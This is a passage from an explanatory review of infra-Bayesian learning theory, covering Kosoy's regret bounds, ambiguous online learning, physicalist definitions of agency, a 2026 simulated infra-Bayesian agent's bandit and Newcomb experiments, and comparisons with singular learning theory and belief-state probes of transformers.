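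### Learning when the outcomes are partly unpredictable

The update keeps an agent consistent but does not guarantee that it learns anything useful. Theorists need regret bounds to guarantee that. Kosoy's thesis proves one for multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and observes an outcome.

In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, while in an imprecise bandit each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, nature may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, but doesn't know which hypothesis is correct.

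For example, a computer might control a city's traffic lights, with one road leading from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema. Residents make the same number of leisure trips on average, but they may switch between the two destinations unpredictably. A hypothesis can specify that the expected numbers of beach and cinema trips add up to a constant, without fixing how the trips are divided. The computer has to learn this constant and choose the timings that keep waiting times low for the worst division.

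Regret over *N* rounds is *N* times the best lower expectation available under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst case that hypothesis allows. This is a weaker standard than comparing the agent with the best arm in hindsight. An agent could have low regret in the traffic problem and still miss an opportunity on days when most people go to the beach.

The bound depends on four assumptions:

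- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
- It does so through linear equations, such as the one for the two kinds of trip. Inequalities are not allowed.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too quickly as the outcome changes.
- Points in a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space represent the hypotheses, and the equations depend linearly on the point.

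Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, combines pessimism about nature with optimism about what the agent does not yet know. It starts with all the hypotheses and picks the one with the best worst case. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a good part of the remaining hypotheses, then repeats the process. The agent does well if the chosen hypothesis is right, and otherwise the outcomes help to correct the mistake.

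The expected regret is at most of the order of

*R* · *S*⁻¹ · *D*_Z² · *D*_W^(5/6) · √*N* + *D*_Z² · *C*,

ignoring logarithmic factors. *D*_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, *D*_W is the number of independent equations for each arm, and *C* is the range of the reward. *R* is similar to a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. *S* depends on the angle at which the averages allowed by a hypothesis meet the edge of the space of outcomes, and a small angle makes learning harder. The number of arms does not appear, so there may be infinitely many. Because total regret grows like √*N*, the average regret per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

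Kosoy also proves lower bounds showing that *R*, *S* and *D*_Z cannot simply be dropped. One bound covers a family of hypotheses that are inequalities, each restricting the average outcome to one side of a plane. For this family, the regret of any algorithm must grow at least like *N*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), where *D* is the dimension of the space. With *D* = 21 this is *N*^0.9, so the average regret falls very slowly. This is a significant restriction because many natural forms of partial knowledge are inequalities, such as "this treatment works at least 70 percent of the time".

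Regret grows only logarithmically with *N* when there is a clear gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms. Kosoy applies this result to repeated two-player games in which the agent does not know the payoffs. Her bound contains the factor (*mn*)^(17/3), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of moves available to the two players. If each has ten moves, the factor is about 200 billion. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret is at most 2 per round and, ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until the players have played more than 100 billion rounds. The algorithm may do much better than the bound guarantees.

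The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, meaning that nature always chooses from its credal sets. IB therefore weakens the usual assumption of realizability. The agent does not need an exact model of the drivers, but one of its hypotheses must correctly describe the limits of what they can do.

### A bound for more general decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the linear equations and lets a hypothesis assign any closed convex set of distributions to each action. An action can be a whole policy for a multi-step episode, so the framework includes a form of reinforcement learning.

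Several hypotheses may be true at once. If an action always has an expected reward of 0.8, then "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.7" are both true. An algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis must earn about 0.7 or more on average, because its regret must be low even on the true hypothesis that guarantees the most reward. The agent is therefore less pessimistic than the maximin rule might suggest, provided some of its hypotheses are specific enough to be useful.

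The main tool is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which other researchers had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A good action should either earn a high reward or help the agent find out which hypothesis is true. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent may have to give up when its actions reveal little difference between its current predictions and the true hypothesis. It depends on a number ε, the largest difference that can go unnoticed. If the coefficient shrinks quickly as ε gets smaller, the problem is easy to learn.

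With credal sets, the agent has to compare its predictions with a set of distributions instead of a single one. Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from the predictions to the set. A prediction of exactly 0.8 is consistent with the hypothesis "at least 0.7", so the distance is zero, even though the hypothesis allows many other values.

Their regret bound for *T* rounds is

regret ≤ 2*T* · dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*).

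Here dec(ε) is the coefficient, β bounds the agent's total prediction error, α bounds the total amount by which it overestimates its rewards, and δ is the probability that these bounds fail. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the main term grows like √*T*.

An agent that uses credal sets can greatly overestimate its rewards even when its predictions are consistent with the true hypothesis, whereas in ordinary learning theory accurate predictions rule this out. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm gives at least 0.7, the arm gives 0.8 every time, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. Its predictions are consistent with the hypothesis but too high in every round.

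Appel and Kosoy therefore construct a predictor that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market's predicted reward is too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit indefinitely, which limits both kinds of error.

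When the number of hypotheses |*H*| is finite, the error limit β is ln(2|*H*|/δ). At δ = 0.01, β is 12.2 for a thousand hypotheses and 19.1 for a million. The agent therefore needs little extra data to handle a much larger class, although it has to update a bettor for every hypothesis.

The bounds also help to separate problems that an agent can learn from those it cannot. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough predictor exists, average regret goes to zero at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. The bounds still leave much uncertainty about how fast an agent can learn. When the coefficient is proportional to √ε, for example, the upper bound on regret grows like *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound like *T*^(1/2), even ignoring prediction errors.

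For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to *D*_Z instead of *D*_Z². For robust Markov decision processes, in which the probability distribution for each change of state can be any member of a set, the new bound grows like √*T*, whereas the best earlier bound grew like *T*^(2/3).

### Predicting a set of possibilities

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem with no probabilities or actions. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists Kosoy's talk on it for June 30.

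The learner has to predict which labels are possible. For example, a program that compresses computer code may need to learn which characters can come next. In the Python language, "2=" at the start of a file must be followed by another equals sign, while "2==" can be followed by "3" or "x" but not by "#". If *h*(*x*) is the true set of possible labels for *x*, the learner predicts a set α, and the label *y* then appears, the prediction is correct when

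*y* ∈ α ⊆ *h*(*x*).

The learner is overconfident when its prediction leaves out the label that appears, and underconfident when its prediction includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. Underconfidence is difficult to correct because the learner may never detect it. If it predicts that both 0 and 1 are possible and keeps seeing 1, it cannot tell whether 0 is impossible or just has not appeared yet.

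One of Kosoy's examples has infinitely many questions. Both 0 and 1 are possible answers to every question except one, whose answer is always 1. The learner does not know which question this is. Over 10,000 rounds, it could predict both answers for each question until it has seen that question 100 times with the answer 1 every time, and then predict only 1. If 0 ever appears, it goes back to predicting both. It can be underconfident at most 100 times, because this happens only on the special question. It can be overconfident at most 100 times, because each of these mistakes requires a different question that has already appeared 100 times, so it makes at most 200 mistakes in total. Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

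She proves that when the number of labels is finite, the best guaranteed number of mistakes in *N* rounds for any class of hypotheses either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √*N* up to logarithmic factors, or equals *N*. The √*N* case does not occur in ordinary online learning, where each question has one correct label.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that no observed label contradicts it. Kosoy leaves the nonrealizable case and sets of probability distributions to future work. She says her first attempts at the nonrealizable case suggest that the usual methods will not work. The theorem therefore covers one ingredient of IB, not a full infra-Bayesian agent.

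### Whether the algorithms can run in practice

These theorems bound how much reward or how many correct predictions an agent loses while learning, but not how long it takes to compute its next action. The analysis in Kosoy's thesis ignores computation time, and the thesis lists as an open problem under what conditions IUCB or another low-regret algorithm could be implemented efficiently.

Appel and Kosoy write that their 2025 algorithm for robust Markov decision processes is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √*T* regret there in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Efficiency is difficult because each action in their framework is a whole policy. With 10 states, 2 possible moves and episodes of 10 steps, there are 2^100 policies that do not use randomness, or about 10^30. A polynomial-time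 algorithm exists for a related game if the agent can see its opponent's moves, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for IB, in which the opponent usually stands for whatever the agent cannot predict.

The optimal algorithm in *Ambiguous Online Learning* has a similar problem. Before each prediction, it compares every possible set of labels. With 30 labels, there are more than a billion sets, and for each one the algorithm has to calculate a quantity that is hard to compute and depends on all the remaining hypotheses.

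Kosoy has made more progress on efficiency in a simpler setting. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), she looks for methods that predict sequences of symbols quickly, have provable limits on their mistakes, and work for a wide variety of sequences. She says few existing methods meet all three requirements. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable pattern, makes few mistakes but cannot run on any computer. Deep learning is fast and versatile but lacks strong guarantees.

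One of her new algorithms is for sequences in which a small machine can work out each symbol from the digits of its position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, a symbol is 0 if its position has an even number of ones in binary and 1 otherwise. (Positions start from zero.) A machine with two states can calculate this by reading the digits one at a time. For a machine with *m* states that reads digits in base *k*, the number of mistakes in the first *n* symbols is at most of the order of

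*km* · log(*km*) · log *n*.

Doubling the length of the sequence therefore adds only a fixed amount to the bound. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and stores a compressed description of past observations.

This is an advance in efficiency, but it does not answer the question about imprecise bandits. The predictor outputs a single next symbol, takes no actions and uses no credal sets, and its guarantee covers only deterministic sequences. Someone would still have to extend the method to hypotheses that leave part of the sequence open, and then to agents whose actions affect what they see. Small IB agents can run without such an advance, as the simulation by Aryal and colleagues shows, but an agent with a rich set of hypotheses probably cannot.

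### Agents as programs that the universe runs

All of these results keep the agent separate from its environment. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes this separation. Its hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, since an agent can be uncertain about both. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. A calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 and displays 391 is running a multiplication in this sense, unlike a sign that happens to have 391 painted on it.

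The agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, so the agent, unlike AIXI, can have goals about things it will never observe.

The theory defines agents by comparing a program with random alternatives. A program's intelligence with respect to a loss function is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy, drawn from a distribution that favors simple ones, would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 would do so, the score is 10 bits. A program is an agent to the extent that it has a high score for some fairly simple loss function. The loss function has to be fairly simple because any program, even one that prints random digits, perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does.

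This definition doesn't depend on how the program works inside, so it could apply to a neural network as well as to a person. But calculating the score requires the expected loss of each alternative policy under a set of hypotheses about the whole universe, and the definition gives no practical way to calculate that for a realistic system.

### What the theory needs as input

To run an IB learning algorithm, someone has to supply:

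- the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive;
- a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action;
- a reward or loss function that the agent can calculate from its actions and observations;
- an environment that returns an observation after each action.

Physicalism also needs hypotheses about physics and computation, and a distribution over policies to compare the program with.

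None of these inputs comes from the weights of a trained network. For a chatbot, researchers could treat its replies as the actions, the user's messages as the observations, and a reward model's score as the reward. The hypotheses are harder to obtain. In the traffic example, a person writes the equations that define the credal sets. A language model gives a single probability distribution over the next token, and no known method finds a credal set in its weights. By contrast, the LLC estimator needs only the weights, a loss function and data.

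Researchers could try to infer credal sets from a network's behavior. If a language model consistently valued a bet paying $100 on red and a bet paying $100 on black at $40 each, it would be acting as if the probability of red were anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. But a model that undervalued all bets would give the same answers. To support the IB description, the same credal set would have to predict the model's choices in many other decisions. Even then, the result would not show where in the network the uncertainty is represented.

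Another possibility is to build a neural network into an infra-Bayesian agent. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound holds for any predictor whose errors have known limits, so a network could replace the betting market if someone established the limits α and β for it. Tests could show that its errors were small in the environments tried, but the theorem requires the limits to hold in every environment consistent with one of the hypotheses. The agent would also need a practical way to choose actions from the network's predictions, which raises the problem of efficiency again.

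Training several networks and treating their predictions as a credal set would be easier. Ten networks might assign probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5 to an event, and the agent could act on the worst of them. However, networks trained on the same data can share mistakes, and the regret bounds would not apply if the true probability were 0.7.

An infra-Bayesian agent could also treat a trained network as part of its environment. For example, a program that decides when to check a chatbot's answers might use hypotheses that set an upper bound on how often the chatbot makes a serious mistake, without predicting each mistake. This would need no access to the weights, but people would still have to write the hypotheses and find evidence that at least one of them was true. The theorems would describe the monitoring program, not how the chatbot works.

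## Attempts to test or simulate infra-Bayesianism

Researchers have twice put parts of IB into code, both times in training programs for people new to alignment research. In August 2022, a team ran a very small version of Kosoy's definition of an agent. In 2026, another team built an agent that uses infra-Bayesian beliefs to choose its actions.

### The 2022 proposal to test the definition of an agent

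The first team belonged to SERI MATS, a mentoring program, and had a month for its project. In *Project proposal*, which appeared on LessWrong on 9 August 2022, the team planned to test the physicalist definition of intelligence, which scores a program by how rarely a random policy does as well. The team wanted to use it for PreDCA, an earlier version of Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy had suggested a formula for the step in which the AI infers what its user wants:

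P(*U*) ∝ 2^(*g* − *K*(*U*)).

Here *U* is a possible goal, *g* is the program's score in bits relative to that goal, and *K*(*U*) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal.

Suppose a program goes through a maze with ten junctions, turning left or right at each, and takes the only one of 1,024 routes that leads to the exit. If its goal is to reach the exit, *g* is 10. The program also turned left at the first junction. If that was its goal, *g* is only 1, because half of all random policies do the same. If the two goals take 6 and 3 bits to describe, the exponents (*g* minus description length) are 4 and −2, so the exit is 64 times as probable. The goal of making exactly those ten turns also has a *g* of 10, but if listing the turns takes 12 bits, this goal is 64 times less probable than the exit.

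The team planned to start on paper by constructing simple agents, along with borderline cases that have no real goal, and checking whether the formula gave the answers people would expect. It would then look for approximations a computer could run and try to recover the goals of artificial agents in toy environments. One reader welcomed the idea of testing the theory but could not tell what the team planned to test.

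Kosoy replied that the scope was extremely ambitious and that real-world demonstrations would take many people many years. She advised the team to begin with the simpler versions of her definitions, which keep the agent separate from its environment. She was far from confident in the formula for goals, which she had written down after only brief thought, and said that theorems would make her much more confident. One theorem might show that observers can infer the long-run goals of a highly intelligent agent almost unambiguously. Another might show that a second agent with better information could then pursue those goals more successfully than the first. She also asked the team to avoid practical implementations that could compete with neural networks until the theory was much further along, and the team agreed.

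A follow-up post later that month, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, describes a simplified design for an AI with separate components for modeling the world and for searching through possible actions. The post mentions an implementation of "a simple example" of inferring an agent's goals, with very small sets of goals, policies and environments, but gives no results. The method also left out the infra-Bayesian part of the theory, because it judged policies by their expected value under a single probability distribution over environments.

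A larger version would have required a lot of computation. If only one random policy in a billion does as well as the program (a score of about 30 bits), finding one by random sampling takes about a billion tries, and each try involves evaluating a policy across many environments. The authors also did not know, even in principle, how to identify the programs running inside a neural network's model of the world. They worried, too, that the method might rate chess programs or biological evolution as more intelligent than people, and as having simpler goals. One of the three authors afterward thought the definitions needed more empirical tests, especially in examples that would carry over to neural networks.

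No such tests seem to have followed. About a year after publishing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly worked on regret bounds for bandits and had made little progress on the paper's open problems. She thought the strongest objection was to the theory's monotonicity principle, which allows only goals for which running more programs never makes things worse. People seem to have goals that violate this principle, since they want to prevent some things, such as suffering. Even a perfect implementation might therefore fail at its purpose of finding people's values.

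### How the 2026 agent stores its beliefs

Before 2026, numerical work on infra-Bayesianism consisted mostly of examples in introductory posts. In May 2022, *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applied the update rule to a concrete infradistribution and found that updates can become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about things that earlier observations made unlikely.

The first working agent came from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three-month part-time projects. Aryal and eleven other participants share first authorship of the paper, which they wrote with their mentor, Paul Rapoport. Kosoy and Appel are not co-authors. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper, and the code is public.

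An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures (scaled probability distributions with an added constant), so a program cannot list them all. But the agent only needs the lowest expected value across the set. Suppose the probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.6. The expected value of any bet changes in a straight line with this probability, so the program only has to check 0.2 and 0.6. With more possible outcomes, the set is a shape with many corners, and the program stores only those. If two a-measures differ only in their constants, the program can also drop the one with the larger constant, since it never gives the lowest value. The infra-Bayesian update turns straight lines into straight lines, so it creates no new corners and the list does not grow as the agent learns.

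The researchers build every belief from single a-measures, which they combine in weighted mixtures for ordinary uncertainty and in unions without weights for Knightian uncertainty. A belief can have several layers of both. Weighted mixtures can take a lot of computation, because the code may need every combination of one corner from each hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two corners each give up to 1,024 combinations.

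For slot machines, the agent summarizes its history by counting each arm's pulls and rewards. If an arm has paid 7 times in 10 pulls, and the agent initially considered payout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely, the odds in favor of 0.7 are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

To choose an action, the agent applies the maximin rule to a fixed list of policies, some of which may choose randomly between actions, and draws an action from the best policy. After seeing the outcome, it updates its counts and a-measures.

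The first experiment checked the code. In four bandit problems with two arms each, the researchers gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and weights as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In this special case the infra-Bayesian update reduces to Bayes' rule, so any difference between the agents would have meant a programming error. With the same random numbers, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret.

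### Two arms with known limits

In the second experiment, the agent knew only that the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps under an adversary's control. The worst-case probability is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulled the second arm.

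A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the allowed probabilities before it can choose. Aryal and colleagues used agents that were each certain the probabilities lay at one corner of the allowed range, and some of these agents always pulled the first arm. They acknowledge that other priors were also reasonable. A uniform prior gives average probabilities of 0.5 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second, so a Bayesian agent with that prior would have chosen the second arm too. The experiment shows that a Bayesian agent's choice can depend on its prior, but not that Bayesian agents usually choose badly here.

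The reported advantage in regret also depends on which Bayesian agent the infra-Bayesian agent is compared with. The researchers measured regret against the better arm in the true environment. The infra-Bayesian agent does worst when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per round. An agent that always pulls the first arm does worst at 0.3 and 0.8, where it loses 0.5. But an agent that tossed a fair coin every round would lose at most 0.25 on average, less than the infra-Bayesian agent's 0.3. The maximin rule maximizes the guaranteed reward (0.4, compared with 0.35 for the coin) rather than minimizing worst-case regret. Kosoy's definition of regret compares the agent with the best reward it could have guaranteed, so by that definition the infra-Bayesian agent has no regret in this problem.

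The agent also learns nothing. It would keep pulling the second arm even if it somehow saw the first pay more often in thousands of rounds. The researchers defend this behavior because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout. If the probabilities were fixed, though, the agent would earn less by ignoring the evidence.

### Newcomb's problem

The third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one. The transparent box always contains a small prize. The opaque box contains a large prize only if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. Once the prediction has been made, taking both boxes always gives more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the opaque box end up with more.

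In the simulation, the small prize was 1 and the large prize 10. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent that takes one box receives 10α on average. An agent that takes both boxes finds the large prize only when the predictor is wrong, so it receives 10(1 − α) + 1, or 11 − 10α. Taking one box is better when

10α > 11 − 10α, or α > 0.55.

If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box pays 9 on average and taking both pays 2. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05 percent for taking one box to pay more on average.

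An agent could also take one box with some probability *p*. Its average reward is then

11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11),

which is a straight line in *p*. The best choice is therefore always *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, except at α = 0.55, where every value gives 5.5. The simulated agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy, with rewards averaged over 1,000 episodes.

The agent knew the payoffs, the prediction's accuracy and exactly how the prediction depended on its policy. It therefore had nothing to learn and faced no uncertainty to which the worst-case rule could apply. Any program that compared whole policies using the same formula would have made the same choices, so the experiment gives little support to IB beyond showing that the software can represent an environment that responds to a policy.

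Aryal and colleagues compare their agent with other decision theories by argument instead of simulation. An agent following causal decision theory takes both boxes because its choice cannot change their contents. An agent following evidential decision theory takes one because that choice is evidence that the large prize is there. Aryal and colleagues argue that this is the wrong reason and that the agent would fail in similar problems. Their own agent has the right reason because they wrote the link between policy and prediction into its model of the world. They say that the same approach finds the best policy in several related problems, some of which require random choices, but they give no figures for these.

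A more demanding experiment would require the agent to learn how the predictor works. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse proved in 2021 that common reinforcement learning methods can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, which remain the best choice when the agent is predicted to follow them. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent predicted to take one box gets 11 by taking both. An agent that learned to take one box would therefore do something these methods cannot. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* formalizes repeated versions of the problem, including a noisy one, but nobody appears to have simulated them with an infra-Bayesian learner.

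### A slot machine with a trap

The fourth experiment is the only one in which the agent both learns and faces Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may also be safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm with probability 0.7 occasionally gives a reward of −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave rewards more often, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior for both. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The table measures regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

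| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
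| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The figures imply that each run lasted 100 rounds and that the trapped arm had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. A median regret of 9.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once. After that pull, it usually had enough evidence about which arm gave rewards more often to switch to the other arm.

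The greedy Bayesian agent with a prior of 1 percent typically pulled the trapped arm about 64 times. It was wrong about the world, but it could have been much less wrong and still avoided the trap. If *r* is its probability for a risky world, then once it knows which arm pays more often, it prefers that arm only when

0.7 − 10*r* > 0.3,

so when *r* is below 4 percent. A Bayesian agent that started at 50 percent, or even 10 percent, would normally have switched to the other arm as well. The large difference in the table comes from comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with an agent that gave a 1 percent chance to something that was 99 percent likely.

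The misspecified agent apparently learned from its mistake. Over 100 pulls, an arm with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one, close to the observed rate of 65 percent. This fits an agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe and then stops. If the catastrophe were irreversible, as in the traps that concern Kosoy, stopping after the first one would be too late. The best argument for the infra-Bayesian agent's behavior is that it is cautious without having to see a catastrophe first.

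In mostly safe worlds, the same caution led to high regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which means it chose the lower-reward arm in 99 of 100 rounds. This arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so the agent can never learn from pulling it that the world is safe. Its regret would keep growing by 0.4 per round, reaching about 400 after 1,000 rounds. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret still grows linearly.

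The infra-Bayesian agent does not need a prior for the risky world, but someone still has to choose which worlds to include, and a bad choice can do as much damage as a bad prior. If the researchers had added a world in which the lower-paying arm was the trapped one, that arm's worst case would have been 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, compared with −9.3 for the higher-paying arm. Once the agent had learned which arm paid more often, the greedy rule would therefore have favored the higher-paying arm, which is the trapped arm in this experiment's risky worlds.

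The experiment does not test IB's regret theorems either. Kosoy's IUCB algorithm begins with the hypothesis that has the best worst case. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, such an algorithm would first assume the world was safe and pull the trapped arm until the outcomes ruled that out. The simulated agent avoids the trap because the researchers combined both worlds into one belief and had the agent prepare for the worse one.

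### What the agent adds to robust reinforcement learning

Planning for the worst case is older than IB. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published work on robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent seeks the policy that does best under the worst probabilities the problem allows. This approach, called robust reinforcement learning, handles problems with many steps, while the infra-Bayesian agent handles only single decisions that it may face repeatedly.

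A robust agent with the same set of possibilities would also have chosen the second arm in the experiment with known limits. In the trap problem, it could have combined the same worst case over safe and risky worlds with ordinary learning about the arms. Aryal and colleagues discuss robust methods but did not run any. Their results show how worst-case reasoning differs from averaging over a prior, but not whether IB does better than robust methods, its closest competitor.

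The update rule is one place where infra-Bayesianism might differ from existing robust methods. Those methods usually assume that nature can choose the worst case separately in each state. The agent can then plan one step at a time without later having a reason to abandon its plan. This assumption fails when the same unknown fact affects both what the agent observes now and the rewards it can get later. In such problems, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent to its plan, while applying Bayes' rule to each distribution may not. A useful experiment would run both updates on the same set of distributions in a problem where they lead to different choices. None of the four experiments makes this comparison.

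Unlike standard robust methods, IB also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy. The simulation of Newcomb's problem had this feature but no Knightian uncertainty, which would be easy to add. Suppose the agent knows only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.6. Taking one box guarantees an average of at least 5, as does taking both. But if the agent tosses a fair coin and the predictor responds to this policy as in the simulation, the agent receives 5.5 on average whatever the accuracy. An infra-Bayesian agent that considers random policies should find this solution, which neither a standard robust method nor a Bayesian agent with a single prior is designed to produce.

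IB's third advantage is Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for robust problems, but the simulation omits their algorithm, which is too slow for practical use. People may also be able to use pessimism without the rest of the theory. A participant in the discussion of Demski's proposal pointed to Michael Cohen's work on cautious agents, which sometimes does this and seems to use IB for intuition at most.

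Aryal and colleagues say that some follow-up work is under way, but none appears to have come out by early October 2026. They want to extend the agent to decisions with several steps, and could start from an algorithm in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* that finds the best policy in a problem with a fixed number of steps and credal sets in place of probabilities. They leave open how to handle continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and function approximation, which in modern reinforcement learning usually means a neural network.

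## Which explanation fits the evidence

The most obvious explanation, that the two theories describe different things, does not fully account for the gap. Any trained network with a loss function has an LLC, whereas an infradistribution describes the beliefs of an agent. But SLT was not applied to networks as soon as its mathematics was ready, and some theories about ideal agents or ideal predictors have been applied to networks.

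### Why SLT waited until 2023

Watanabe had published his learning coefficient by 2009, and the other main parts of the LLC estimator were available by 2012, but Lau and colleagues put them together only in 2023. Experiments followed quickly, and by the end of 2024 Timaeus had scaled the estimator to models with billions of parameters. Researchers needed both a quantity that described networks and a way to calculate it with a practical amount of computation.

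The dates do not completely separate the two explanations. The 2023 paper that introduced the estimator also introduced the local version of Watanabe's coefficient, which describes a single trained network. By then, computers had also become much faster, and alignment researchers had only just taken an interest in SLT. The most likely reason for at least part of the long delay is that few people had wanted to compare two trained networks with the same architecture. Judging by their use of the WBIC, statisticians mostly wanted to choose between models, and the global coefficient suited that purpose.

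Making the estimator work on large models took more effort. Timaeus had worried that these models would need too many samples, but found that a few hundred samples from a handful of separate runs often gave consistent results. It also split large models across several processors and adjusted the sampling step size with a technique from RMSProp, a training algorithm. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

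Separate runs can give consistent results that are still wrong, because all of them may leave the region they are supposed to measure. Ji and colleagues found this in their tests on Pythia-1B. They could find it only because they had an estimator to run, so even an imperfect estimator was enough to expose SLT to criticism from outside the group that developed it.

### A theory of ideal predictors that reached transformers

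Computational mechanics is a useful comparison for IB. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young began developing it in the late 1980s to study what a system must store about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Its central objects are defined for an ideal predictor, without reference to a network's weights. Researchers nevertheless used it in experiments on transformers in 2024.

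Suppose a source of symbols has three hidden states, each with a different most likely symbol, A, B or C. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the new state's most likely symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. A predictor that receives only the symbols predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these by Bayes' rule. The three probabilities together are its belief state.

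A predictor that starts with no information has the following belief states after a few short sequences:

| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Because the probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole.

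Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for this pattern inside a network. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from a source of this kind and gave it no information about the hidden states. The residual stream is a list of numbers, or activations, that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated the ideal belief state for each sequence and then fitted a linear probe,

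*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*,

where *a* is the list of activations, *b* is the ideal belief state, and the matrix *W* and the vector *c* are whatever values minimize the average squared error. When they plotted the probe's output, the fractal appeared. It became sharper as training progressed. A linear probe can only rotate, stretch, shift and flatten the activations, so it could hardly have created such an intricate pattern itself.

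The network was trained to give probabilities for the next symbol, and for this source those probabilities determine the belief state, so the probe might have found nothing beyond the network's ordinary output. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An ideal predictor gives even odds for the next symbol both just before and just after the first random bit, but afterward it has to store that bit to predict the third. The researchers found that the network represented such belief states differently, although they had to combine activations from several layers to see this.

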